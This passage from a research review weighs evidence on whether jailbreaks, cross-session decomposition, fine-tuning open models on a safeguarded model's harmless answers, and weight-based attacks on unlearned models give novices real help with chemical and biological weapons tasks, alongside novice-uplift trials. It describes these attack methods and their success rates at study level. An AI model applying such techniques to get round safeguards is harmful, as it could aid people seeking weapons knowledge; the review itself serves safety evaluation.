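These results are good evidence that a target can supply facts that a weak attacker's model lacks. The evidence is limited, however, because Brown and colleagues treated an answer as correct when three strong models agreed on it, and two of those models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are open-weight. Both therefore answered all 50 questions "correctly" by definition, so an attacker with the hardware to run either one would not have needed the safeguarded target.

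### The same questions for different targets

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* isolates the target's contribution more strictly by using the same questions for every target. One open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, which never refused, did all the attacker's work against eight targets. For each request, four judge models compared the final answers from two targets and chose the one that offered more practical help. A comparison counted only if at least three judges agreed.

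In two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, larger targets tended to produce more useful final answers. The larger models also refused more, so differences in refusal can't explain this. The smallest Gemma model answered 94.6% of the questions without any refusal, and the largest answered 85.9%. For Qwen, the figures were 98.6% and 94.7%. The answers the larger models did give must therefore have contributed more. They may have contained more knowledge, or clearer explanations of information the assembling model already had.

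Refusals seem to matter more in comparisons between model families. DeepSeek's model flatly refused 11.1% of the questions, more than any other target, and its final answers were comparatively weak. GPT-5.2 flatly refused only 1.8% but partly refused 19.2%, and its final answers were still competitive with those from the other targets. The paper's explanation is that a partial refusal can still contain pieces the attacker's model can use.

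These comparisons depend entirely on which answers the judge models preferred. According to the paper, some pairs of judges agreed poorly, and experts would have to review the answers before anyone could draw conclusions about real harm. A judge's preference for one answer over another also doesn't show that either is correct.

Leaving out the requests on which the judges disagreed can also exaggerate the differences. Suppose at least three judges agreed on 300 of the 600 requests and chose the larger target on 210 of those. The win rate would be 70%, although the larger target clearly won on only 35% of all requests.

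The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect better models to reveal more. Let R be the probability that the assembled answer is a forbidden one. Let R\* be the same probability for an ideal model, one whose replies perfectly match the patterns in the training text. If the attacker asks k questions of the same general kind, then

|R − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2),

where Δ measures how far the real model's replies depart, on average, from the ideal model's. As models improve, Δ shrinks and R has to move towards R\*. The theorem treats the target as a way of reaching knowledge that was already scattered through its training text. If that text doesn't contain the ingredients of a forbidden answer, R\* is low and a better model won't create the danger.

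The bound is probably too loose to predict anything about real attacks. Probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for five questions the bound is useless once Δ exceeds 0.4. Δ accumulates over a whole reply, so a departure of only 0.01 per word adds up to 3 over 300 words.

A small experiment in the same paper controls what the target has learned. The researchers took 100 everyday how-to instructions, broke each one into separate facts, and added only the facts to the training text of very small models. Larger versions of these models gave a higher probability to the complete instructions, even though the training text did not contain them. This fits the idea that a model can combine separate facts into a procedure.

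But the comparison set, another 100 instructions, also had its facts in the training text. A set whose facts weren't in the training text would have shown how much of the improvement came from the facts and how much came from larger models being better at predicting any text.

### Training the attacker's model on harmless answers

In all of these experiments, the attacker's model uses the target's replies while it works on the forbidden request. It can also be trained on such replies beforehand. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues took open-weight models that don't refuse requests and trained them on a stronger model's answers to harmless chemistry questions. They then tested the open models, without access to the stronger model, on eight tasks about chemical weapons.

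They measured how much of the gap between the weak and the strong model the training closed:

share of the gap recovered = (F − W) / (S − W).

W is the open model's score before training, F is its score after training, and S is the strong model's score on the forbidden tasks once a jailbreak has got past its refusals. If the open model scored 2 points for its bread recipes before training and 3.6 after, and the strong model scored 6, the training would have recovered 40% of the gap between W and S.

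With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the strong model, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%. When Claude 4 Opus, a stronger model, provided the harmless answers, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 71.1%. That figure still uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as S, so it doesn't mean Llama 3.3 70B got 71% of the way to Claude 4 Opus. More training data also improved performance, up to 10,000 examples on some tasks but only up to about 500 on others.

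An open model might improve in this way without learning anything from the target, and Kaunismaa and colleagues tested several such explanations:

- They trained the open models on their own answers to similar questions. This produced little or no improvement, so practice at answering chemistry questions wasn't enough.
- They trained them on a similar amount of text from free chemistry textbooks, again with little or no improvement.
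- They kept the length of the answers roughly constant, because their grading favoured longer ones.
- They used the strong model's answers on other subjects, which had much the same style. Answers about another branch of chemistry recovered only 7% to 11% of the gap and answers about biology 17%, compared with 29% to 34% for the branch closest to the forbidden tasks.

Together, these controls show that the content of the strong model's answers made the difference. The textbook comparison is limited evidence because the books stopped at undergraduate level and didn't contain answers to specific questions. More advanced public sources in a suitable form might have done better.

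It is harder to tell whether the open models gained new knowledge or became better at using what they had. The researchers screened out the most dangerous substances, so the open models can't have just memorised answers to the eight tasks. Suppose a model trained on 5,000 cake and pastry recipes then wrote a better recipe for bread. It may have learned to give temperatures and times in a sensible order and already known the proportions for bread, or it may have learned facts about dough that also apply to bread.

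The tasks that stopped improving after 500 examples fit the first explanation better, since so few examples can't contain much chemistry. The continued improvement on the other tasks looks more like learning. Testing the open models on individual facts before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations, because better use of old knowledge shouldn't give a model facts it lacked before.

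The safeguards did hold something back. In a matched comparison, training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9% of the gap and training on harmless ones 33.7%, so restricting the attacker to harmless answers removed about a third of the gain. Adding stricter filters made no visible difference. Once the researchers had found harmless questions that a heavily filtered system would answer, its answers recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% for answers from an unfiltered model. (A model graded all of these results. Specialists compared 120 pairs of answers from half of the tasks and agreed with the grader's preference in 88% of cases.)

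The attacker needs a different sort of domain expertise for this kind of attack. He has to pick a harmless subject close enough to the forbidden task, but he doesn't have to divide up the task. He would have lost most of the benefit if he had picked the wrong branch of chemistry. A chemist could easily choose a suitable subject, and a novice could probably get a model to suggest one.

### Targets with suppressed knowledge

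Another way to vary the target is to remove its knowledge of the forbidden subject. Machine unlearning tries to do this through further training meant to leave the model's other knowledge intact. If an attack on such a model still succeeds, either the attacker's side supplied the answer or the unlearning did not work.

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues used unlearning to remove knowledge of dangerous biology from a small Llama model. Its score on multiple-choice questions fell from 70.7% to 28.0%, barely above guessing. Experienced red-teamers then tried to get free-text answers to 43 such questions through conversation. They succeeded on 22 (51.2%), while six automated attacks together succeeded on 25.6%.

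The red-teamers had no technical experience in biosecurity, so most of those answers probably came from the target. This is some of the best evidence that a person can extract specialist facts without knowing the subject. However, Li and colleagues compared the attacks only with one another. The evidence would be stronger if they had also shown how the unlearned model did on the same 43 questions without an attack, because the multiple-choice score can't serve as a baseline for free-text answers. The red-teamers may also have brought in outside knowledge, since one who worked on a different defence mentioned using text from another language model.

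Li and colleagues suspect that attackers may need experience in the subject to recover highly technical knowledge, mainly because the success rate was lower than in their other experiments, which used ordinary harmful requests. But the lowest rate in those experiments was only half a percentage point higher, at 51.7%, and they warn against comparing the two settings. Better evidence is that the red-teamers struggled to succeed within the usual 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues had to remove the time limit. To find out whether the missing expertise caused the difficulty, they would have needed biologists to attempt the same questions.

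More recently, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested a wider range of unlearning methods in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, applying five to two small open-weight models. They then attacked the models with two kinds of scripted conversation, and with a method that uses the model's weights to find text that weakens the unlearning. The table shows scores on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. Before unlearning, Llama 3 8B scored 69.1% and Zephyr 7B scored 65.9%.

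| Model | Unlearning method | No attack | Better of two conversations | Attack using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | RMU | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| Llama | ELM | 33.2% | 25.9% | 49.1% |
| Llama | NPO | 29.5% | 25.3% | 54.2% |
| Llama | SimNPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama | OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.7% | 62.5% |
| Zephyr | RMU | 31.7% | 30.9% | 36.4% |
| Zephyr | ELM | 26.6% | 54.1% | 49.3% |
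| Zephyr | NPO | 25.3% | 27.2% | 51.7% |
| Zephyr | SimNPO | 45.6% | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Zephyr | OrthoGrad | 30.7% | 29.6% | 47.4% |

Attacks that used the weights raised the score by more than 15 points in seven of the ten cases, while conversational attacks did so in only one, Zephyr with ELM. All five of Llama's scores under conversational attack are within a point of the 25% expected from guessing, and in four of those cases it scored higher with no attack.

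A model can score at guessing level and still have the knowledge. Diamant and colleagues scored each answer by checking which of the four letters the model considered most likely, so a model that ignored the question and always chose the same letter would still get about a quarter right. Some of the Llama models probably did something like this, because a score of exactly 24.67% appears seven times in their biology results, across two unlearning methods and several kinds of added text. The OrthoGrad model clearly retained knowledge despite such a score. It scored 24.7% in conversation but 62.5% under the weight attack, not far below its original 69.1%.

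RMU resisted every attack on Llama, but the unlearning had damaged much more than the dangerous knowledge. The model's score fell from 60.1% to 40.2% on a general test of academic subjects, and from 100% to 26% on harmless questions close to the dangerous subject. Li and colleagues also used RMU on a Llama model of the same size, with settings that lowered its general score only from 63.8% to 61.3%, and their red-teamers recovered knowledge from it. The contrast suggests that a target may resist extraction partly because it has lost much of its general ability. On Zephyr, however, RMU left the general score almost unchanged and still limited the weight attack to 36.4%, though it halved the score on closely related harmless questions.

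Diamant and colleagues also varied the knowledge the attacker supplies by adding several solved questions before each test question. These came from the dangerous subject, closely related harmless biology, or ordinary school and college biology. The examples didn't help against most of the unlearning methods. But with ELM on Zephyr, the score rose from 26.6% to 39.7% with examples from the dangerous subject, 47.1% with related harmless ones and 55.8% with ordinary biology.

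If an attacker needed to know the forbidden subject, the dangerous examples should have helped more than the ordinary biology ones. Ordinary biology also helped more with the ELM version of Llama, although the gains were small and the dangerous examples lowered the score. In these two cases, school-level biology would have helped an attacker more than specialist knowledge. A plausible explanation is that dangerous vocabulary triggers the suppression, while ordinary biology brings the model back to the general subject without triggering it.

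### What recovery proves about the source

When an attack recovers suppressed knowledge, researchers still have to rule out that the attacker supplied it. Diamant and colleagues ran into this problem with a further attack, in which another model wrote the prompts. Some prompts contained the answer, and the researchers found a way to detect those. But they couldn't reliably detect prompts that contained only hints, such as a remark about the process the question asked for, so they left the attack out of their results. Wei and colleagues' transcripts carry the same risk, since a knowledgeable model wrote the questions there too.

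This objection applies less to the weight attack, which places the same text before every question. One text can hardly contain the answers to a whole test, so the seven models whose scores rose sharply almost certainly still had the knowledge. The conversational attack on Zephyr with ELM supports the same conclusion, because its script was not written around the answers and the model scored far above both guessing and its score without an attack.

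This shows where the answers came from in the experiment, but a real attacker might not need the unlearned model. Anyone with its weights could usually download the original version instead, which scored higher than any of the recovered ones. The result matters more for models available only in unlearned form. If a company keeps the weights private, outsiders have to rely on conversation, which recovered little from most of these models. But those conversations were scripted. The people in Li and colleagues' experiment could adapt to each reply, and they got far more out of a similar model without knowing the biology.

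## Whether the extracted answers are correct and whether a non-expert can tell

The red-teamers who got biology answers out of a model without knowing any biology were in an experiment where the researchers already had the right answers. A real attacker has no answer key. A wrong reply from the target supplies no knowledge, whatever grade a judge model gives it. If only some replies are wrong, an attacker without expertise benefits only if the errors are rare or he can spot them.

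A short calculation shows how these two conditions interact. Let c be the chance that the target gets one point of a recipe right, and d the chance that the attacker notices and corrects an error. With n independent points, the chance of ending up with a fully correct recipe is

(c + (1 − c) × d)ⁿ.

Take eight points, a novice who never notices an error (d = 0) and a baker who catches four errors in five (d = 0.8):

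| Target's accuracy per point | Novice | Baker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 85% |
| 99% | 92% | 98% |

Whether attackers need domain expertise depends partly on how often jailbroken models give wrong answers, which researchers can measure. Expertise doubles the chance of a working recipe when the model is wrong one time in ten, but hardly matters when it is wrong one time in a hundred.

### Jailbreaks that produced nonsense

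Early evidence suggested that the answers were often worthless. In *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, meaning output that looked like a forbidden answer but was false, off-topic or incoherent. They tested 28 models with 16 attack methods. After running the usual judge model, they also checked whether the text was coherent, whether any code in it ran, and whether its facts matched reference answers, some written by human experts.

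On 100 new or revised requests, the extra checks cut the average success rate against Vicuna 7B from 49%, according to HarmBench's own judge, to 24%. Human experts also reviewed a separate sample of 200 outputs and rejected 110 of them. The HarmBench judge had passed 40 of those 110, along with 70 that the experts accepted, so the experts rejected more than a third of the outputs it passed.

A novice would notice some of these failures, though, such as a reply about cake to a request for a bread recipe. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies more usefully, into refusals, irrelevant replies, unhelpful replies, incorrect replies and successes. An attacker without expertise can discard the first two kinds and probably much of the third, such as a recipe that says only to mix the ingredients and bake them. He needs expertise mainly to recognize incorrect replies,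 which are detailed and on topic but wrong.

Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4-based judging overestimated success by an average of 27% compared with human graders. Their own automated method compares each reply with a reference answer generated by GPT-3.5. If the reference answer for a bread recipe contains a mistake, a reply with the same mistake could pass as correct.

Neither study establishes that jailbreaking caused the errors. A small model that writes a bad bread recipe under a jailbreak might have written a bad one anyway. Mei and colleagues found that closed models, including GPT-4, tended to produce genuinely harmful output more often than open ones, which suggests that some of the errors came from the models' weakness. To separate the two causes, researchers need to know how well the same model answers when nothing makes it refuse.

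### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made this comparison by training or instructing models to refuse questions that have known answers. Most of the questions were school and competition maths, and another 1,000 were multiple-choice questions about biology. They also reworded some maths problems to sound alarming without changing the underlying maths, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused them without added training or instructions. They then tried eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were correct.

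The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

tax = (B − J) / B.

B is the share of questions the model gets right before anyone makes it refuse. J is the share it gets right under the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. Refusals are excluded so that a jailbreak that often fails to get an answer isn't mistaken for one that makes the model's answers less accurate.

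For example, Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of a set of primary-school maths problems. Suppose a jailbreak gets it to answer 500 out of 1,000 such problems and 400 of the answers are right. J is then 400 / 500, or 80%, and the tax is (93.9 − 80) / 93.9, or about 15%. The worst real attack on this model had a tax of 91%, which means J was about 8.5%. The model got only eight or nine of every 100 problems it answered right. The highest tax in the study was 92%.

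The attacks that reduced accuracy most were ones in which another model rewrote the question, probably because the rewriting sometimes lost or changed something and the target then answered a different question. That may not be the whole explanation, because at least one of these attacks still reduced accuracy even though the researchers had told the rewriting model to keep the core information unchanged.

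Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including a plain instruction that cancelled the instruction to refuse. The models could therefore still answer correctly, and the loss of accuracy came from how the attacker asked. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation between an attack's success rate and how much it reduced accuracy, so a novice who chose the jailbreak with the highest published success rate could easily end up with one of the worst for accuracy.

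The wrong answers were not always obviously wrong either. In one problem, a worker is paid in cargo and gets several raises, and the model has to work out how much more he earns than a colleague over 20 shipments. The model correctly answered 20 kilograms when the wording was harmless. Under a jailbreak, on the alarming version of the same problem, it gave a detailed explanation but applied the raises wrongly and answered 7. A reader could find this mistake by redoing the arithmetic, but would need some knowledge of yeast to find an error about it.

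### The tax on stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced the accuracy of larger Llama models about as much as that of smaller ones. In May 2026, four Anthropic researchers reported in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that the company's more capable models lost less accuracy. They tested Claude models under 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason at maximum effort, lost 7.7%. These results suggest that developers can't count on jailbreaks to spoil many of the answers extracted from more capable models.

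The table gives the share of correct answers for these two models, averaged over all 28 jailbreaks.

| Question set | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP Bio | 82.2% | 55.1% | 33% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 2% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7% | 37.5% | 30% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| VCT Text | 47.9% | 32.7% | 32% | 71.9% | 67.4% | 6% |
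| CloningScenarios | 57.6% | 39.7% | 31% | 97.0% | 73.2% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

Nearly two thirds of Opus's average loss comes from CloningScenarios, whose questions describe long laboratory procedures. Opus's average loss on the other four sets is 3.5%.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks disguise the question, so the model has to work out what is being asked before it can answer. Weaker models often fail at this step, which explains much of the gap between Haiku and Opus. The strongest attack in the study, which also got past Anthropic's deployed filters, caused almost no loss of accuracy.

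Guessing makes the weaker model's loss look smaller than it is. WMDP Bio has four options per question, and after correcting for guesses, Haiku scores 76% without a jailbreak and 40% with one, a loss of nearly half. The same correction raises Opus's loss only from 2% to 3%. The trend towards smaller losses in stronger models is therefore, if anything, steeper than in the published scores.

Jailbreaks also reduce accuracy less on questions that test recall than on questions that require reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where reasoning before answering hardly helps, and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where it helps a lot. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because it rests on five question sets that differ in other ways. If the pattern is real, an attacker who needs isolated facts will lose less accuracy than one who needs the target to work through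 a problem. In the bread example, the target would still give the right oven temperature but make mistakes when adapting a recipe to a different flour.

The 2026 result doesn't simply overturn the 2025 one, because the two studies used different kinds of jailbreak. The largest losses in 2025 came from jailbreaks in which a model rewrote the question, whereas all 28 jailbreaks in the 2026 study apply a fixed template without any such rewriting. The later study therefore shows that strong models cope well with disguised questions, but not that they can answer correctly after another model has garbled the question. An attacker can avoid that problem by choosing a different jailbreak, however, so the result still weakens the case for treating the jailbreak tax as a defence. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on the tax when they argue that a model is safe to release.

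The two studies also count refusals differently. Nikolić and colleagues leave them out, while Zhu and colleagues calculate accuracy over every question, so a refusal presumably counts as a wrong answer. Some of the accuracy loss that Zhu and colleagues report may therefore come from refusals.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they used harmless questions and assumed losses on forbidden ones would be similar, that they studied only Claude models, and that most of their jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current filters. The low average loss therefore includes many attacks that would not have got an answer from the deployed product.

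A novice might also get less accurate answers than the reported scores suggest. For every jailbreak and question set, the researchers tried ten ways of phrasing the request and kept the best score, which they could identify because they had the answers. No phrasing was best in more than about a fifth of cases, and using only one would have lowered most jailbroken scores by several percentage points. An attacker without an answer key could test phrasings on harmless questions whose answers he can look up, but he couldn't be sure that the best phrasing for those would also be best for the forbidden question.

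### Errors that remain without a tax

A jailbreak that costs no accuracy leaves the target exactly as reliable as it was before, which may not be very reliable. Opus 4.6 scored the same on ProtocolQA with and without jailbreaks, and was wrong on a third of the questions both times. On WMDP Bio the jailbroken model got 87.8% right. If a recipe depended on eight points of that difficulty, with independent errors, all eight would be right about 35% of the time. (Test-writers look for hard questions, so the steps of a real task may well be easier.)

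Jailbreaks seem to reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks than on single questions. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks that required searches and other tools to a version of Opus 4.6 that doesn't refuse requests. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Across nine jailbreaks, its score fell by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The same model lost only 8% to 15% on the single-question sets.

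This matters for a novice, who wants a whole task done and may not know which individual questions to ask. But the researchers had to adapt jailbreaks designed for single questions to long tasks, and they warn that a more sophisticated attacker might lose less performance. At least one of the jailbreaks did badly, apparently because it interfered with the task instructions, and an attacker could fix that.

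The 2024 view that jailbreaks mostly yield nonsense is therefore out of date for strong models answering single questions. These models' own mistakes now cause more of the wrong answers than the jailbreak does. On WMDP Bio, for example, Opus gets 10.1% of questions wrong without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks add only 2.1 percentage points.

A novice could catch errors caused by the jailbreak more easily than errors in what the target has learned. If one jailbreak garbles a question, another will probably garble it differently or not at all, so asking several times should expose the problem. If three independent answers each have an 80% chance of being right, at least two will be right in about 90% of cases. But if the target has learned something false about yeast, it will tend to repeat the falsehood each time, and the agreement will make the novice more confident in it. As the jailbreak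 tax falls, more of the remaining errors will be of this second kind.

### Whether a non-expert would notice

Wei and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how well people judge such outputs outside their own field. They recruited ten doctoral researchers in electrical engineering and computer science to grade 40 outputs, many about subjects like chemistry and biology. Ten outputs came from each of the judge model's four grades, from refusal to full success. Five researchers saw only the request and the output, while the other five also saw the judge model's reasoning.

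The unguided group's grades had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the judge's, compared with 0.90 for the guided group. The unguided graders found the task difficult and tended to rate outputs as more practically useful than the judge did.

A correlation of 0.52 is lower than it sounds. A quarter of the sample consisted of outputs that the judge had graded as refusals. Someone who recognised those ten and gave the other 30 a single identical grade would reach a correlation of about 0.77 without understanding any chemistry. The unguided graders did worse than this, so their attempts to tell useful answers from useless ones seem to have added little except noise. (Some of the noise may come from five people using the same scale differently.)

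Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge's reasoning gave the second group the subject knowledge they lacked, and that the judge therefore "aligns closely with expert human judgment". The claim about expert judgment doesn't follow, because no expert in chemistry or biology graded anything. The study measures agreement with the judge model, which might be wrong.

The guided graders may have deferred to the judge. Suppose someone who has never baked reads a recipe, followed by a fluent explanation that it deserves only partial credit because the rising time is too short. He will probably give it partial credit, whether or not the explanation is correct. The graders also had little time to check a technical argument, since they had two hours to grade 40 outputs, or about three minutes each.

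Deference is unlikely to explain all of the increase. If the judge's explanation is that a recipe gives no oven temperature, a non-expert can confirm this by reading the recipe. Such explanations would improve his grading of incomplete answers without requiring him to trust the judge. They would help much less with false answers, because he can't confirm by reading a recipe that 90 °C is too cool for bread.

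Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing some graders reasoning for a wrong grade. If agreement with the wrong grade rose as sharply, the graders were deferring. Specialists could also grade the same 40 outputs without seeing the judge's reasoning, which would show whether the guided group had become more accurate or only agreed more with the judge. Until someone runs such a test, the 0.90 is weak evidence that the judge is accurate and fairly good evidence that non-experts accept a model's account of a subject they don't know.

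A novice attacker who asks a second model to check his extracted recipe will probably believe whatever answer that model gives. Nikolić and colleagues see a similar problem for researchers, who use models to grade dangerous answers without knowing whether those models have the expertise to do it.

The unguided graders' leniency is also evidence, though imperfect, that novices may accept wrong answers. The graders were lenient compared with the judge, but the judge may sometimes have been too strict. They also could not look anything up. But doctoral researchers are used to reading technical text critically, and many novices would presumably do worse.

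A novice's leniency in judging answers matters less when the answers are easy to test. Mei and colleagues checked code by running it, as an attacker could, but for chemistry and biology they relied on reference answers from experts, which a novice attacker wouldn't have.

### The shortage of specialist checks

Few studies have had subject specialists check jailbreak outputs. The review of 200 outputs by Mei and colleagues comes closest, and human experts also wrote their reference answers on chemistry and biology. But Mei and colleagues don't describe the reviewers' fields or report how many of the 110 rejected outputs contained factual errors. The specialists who checked Kaunismaa and colleagues' results only compared pairs of answers, so some of the answers they preferred may still have been wrong.

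Larger sets of human grades exist, but their size doesn't make up for missing expertise. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses 859 human-graded responses to calibrate its automated judges. Nine reviewers graded the same 40 responses to see how well they agreed, and a single reviewer then graded the rest, about 95% of the set.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that expert grading is costly and hard to scale. The paper compares six widely used automated judges with human grades on two existing datasets. The comparison can show which judge best matches the human graders, but if those graders were too lenient about chemistry, that judge will be too.

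The most informative study would give the same jailbreak outputs to specialists and novices and record which errors each group found. It would measure how accurate the target model is on forbidden subjects and how likely a reader is to catch a mistake, which are the two quantities in the calculation about the novice and the baker. Without such a study, the best available evidence comes from trials in which novices use a model's answers to do a task and researchers grade the result.

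## What people without expertise achieve with model help

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker was a program or a practised red-teamer. Developers' thresholds, however, concern how much more a person without expertise can do with a model's help. That may depend on the kind of task. For example, a novice baker using a model might correctly answer a written question about rising times but still produce a flat loaf.

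Two trials from February 2026 tested novices on the two kinds of task separately, one with biology questions answered at a computer and the other with laboratory work. Both compared people who had models with people who had the internet but no language model, which is close to OpenAI's baseline of the tools available in 2021. The trials can therefore measure what models add to a search engine, but not whether a safeguarded model adds anything to an open-weight one that the novice could have downloaded.

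### Answering questions at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, worked through six sets of written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long coding task, with or without models. People with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task, but only an hour and a half per question in four of the eight task sets.

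Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Someone who is right 5% of the time has odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. That fits the paper's own estimate that accuracy rose from approximately 5% to over 17%. The novices therefore still got more than four in five answers wrong, although they were right about three and a half times as often.

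The scoring tends to produce low accuracies that rise quickly as knowledge improves. In three of the sets, a participant had to pick every true statement from a list and no false ones. Suppose a list has six statements and a novice judges each correctly 60% of the time, independently. He gets the whole question right with probability 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If a model raises his accuracy on each statement to 75%, that probability rises to 0.75⁶, or about 18%. A fairly modest gain in knowledge could therefore produce an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found. The strict score may still be the right one for an attacker, since one wrong step can ruin a recipe.

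Experts had answered four of the sets without models, and novices with models beat them on three. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. The experts did better on a test of basic molecular biology techniques, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison shows that a novice with models and plenty of time can match a specialist who has less time and no models. It is weak evidence about specialists who have the same amount of time, and weaker still about those who also have the models.

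In the longest task, the models made no clear difference. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that models didn't clearly help because everyone was given the published paper the task was based on, so participants had to understand a source instead of finding one. If so, much of the models' value in the other tasks may have come from locating and explaining public knowledge. On a different task, one participant without models complained that the sources they found were "far too complex for me to understand". Only about 15 people did the longest task, so the researchers' explanation is tentative.

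### Why models did better alone

On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the novices who had models to help them. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the most out of the models.

Getting those higher scores took very little skill with models, so they don't clearly support the view that such skill is what counts. On the written questions, the researchers gave each model just the question, without worked examples. The novices could have done the same, and most of them did at some point ask a model for the answer outright. They seem to have had more trouble deciding which model to believe and when to leave its answer unchanged. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

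A novice also couldn't have known which model was best, since the researchers needed the correct answers to identify it. On one test of work with human pathogens, the novices scored about the same as the average model (41.3% and 41.1%). On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, they scored 27.8%, ahead of both the average model (10.7%) and the best one (21.1%). That exception is a little doubtful because a few participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on that set early.

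Deferring to a model works well when someone else has written the question, as in this trial and in Brown and colleagues' biology test, but a novice attacker would have to write their own questions.

The novices also trusted their results too much, which matters if nobody checks them. When participants with models said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average. People without models were even more overconfident, averaging about 35% at the same stated confidence.

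### Whether participants had to get past refusals

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with model access did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. They infer that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the percentage makes it look.

The 89.6% figure covers everyone whose notes didn't describe a struggle with safety filters. Participants wrote these free-form notes after each task, in response to questions about what had helped or frustrated them but not about refusals specifically, and a language model then labelled the notes. The figure therefore combines people who talked a model out of refusing, people who never met a refusal, and people who met one, switched to another model and didn't think it worth mentioning.

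The paper also leaves unclear what the 89.6% counts. All 22 percentages it reports for this group fit a total of 77, but only 57 people took part. The figure is probably 69 out of 77 items other than people, each perhaps one person's work on one set of tasks. The labels also look unreliable, because the labelling model applied "LLM refusal" to 22% of the internet-only group, who had no language model to refuse them.

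Some of the tasks triggered safeguards. When the researchers gave the longest task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who met such refusals could have switched to another model. The researchers' system logged nearly every query, so counting the refusals in those logs would be far more informative than the notes.

Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, and the paper reports that they included expert red-teamers. So the trial is good evidence of what people without knowledge of biology can do with a model that answers, but weak evidence that a beginner can get answers from a model that tends to refuse. The 2024 user study in which beginners jailbroke GPT-3.5 is more direct evidence of that, although GPT-3.5 was a much easier target.

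### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices carry out practical work. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they fit OpenAI's definition of a novice better than Zhang and colleagues' film and English graduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

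Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The instructions gave the goal of each task but no method, and participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The developers' safety classifiers were switched off, so the trial shows how far a novice might get without safeguards, but not whether a novice could get past them.

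Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, and the main question was how many people would complete all three. In the group with models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), and in the internet-only group, 5 of 76 did (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
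|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

Models helped most clearly with cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing over several generations, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger and statistically significant (80% succeeded with models and 63% without). This comparison is less reliable, because excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups differ in other ways. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

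### What nine completions can show

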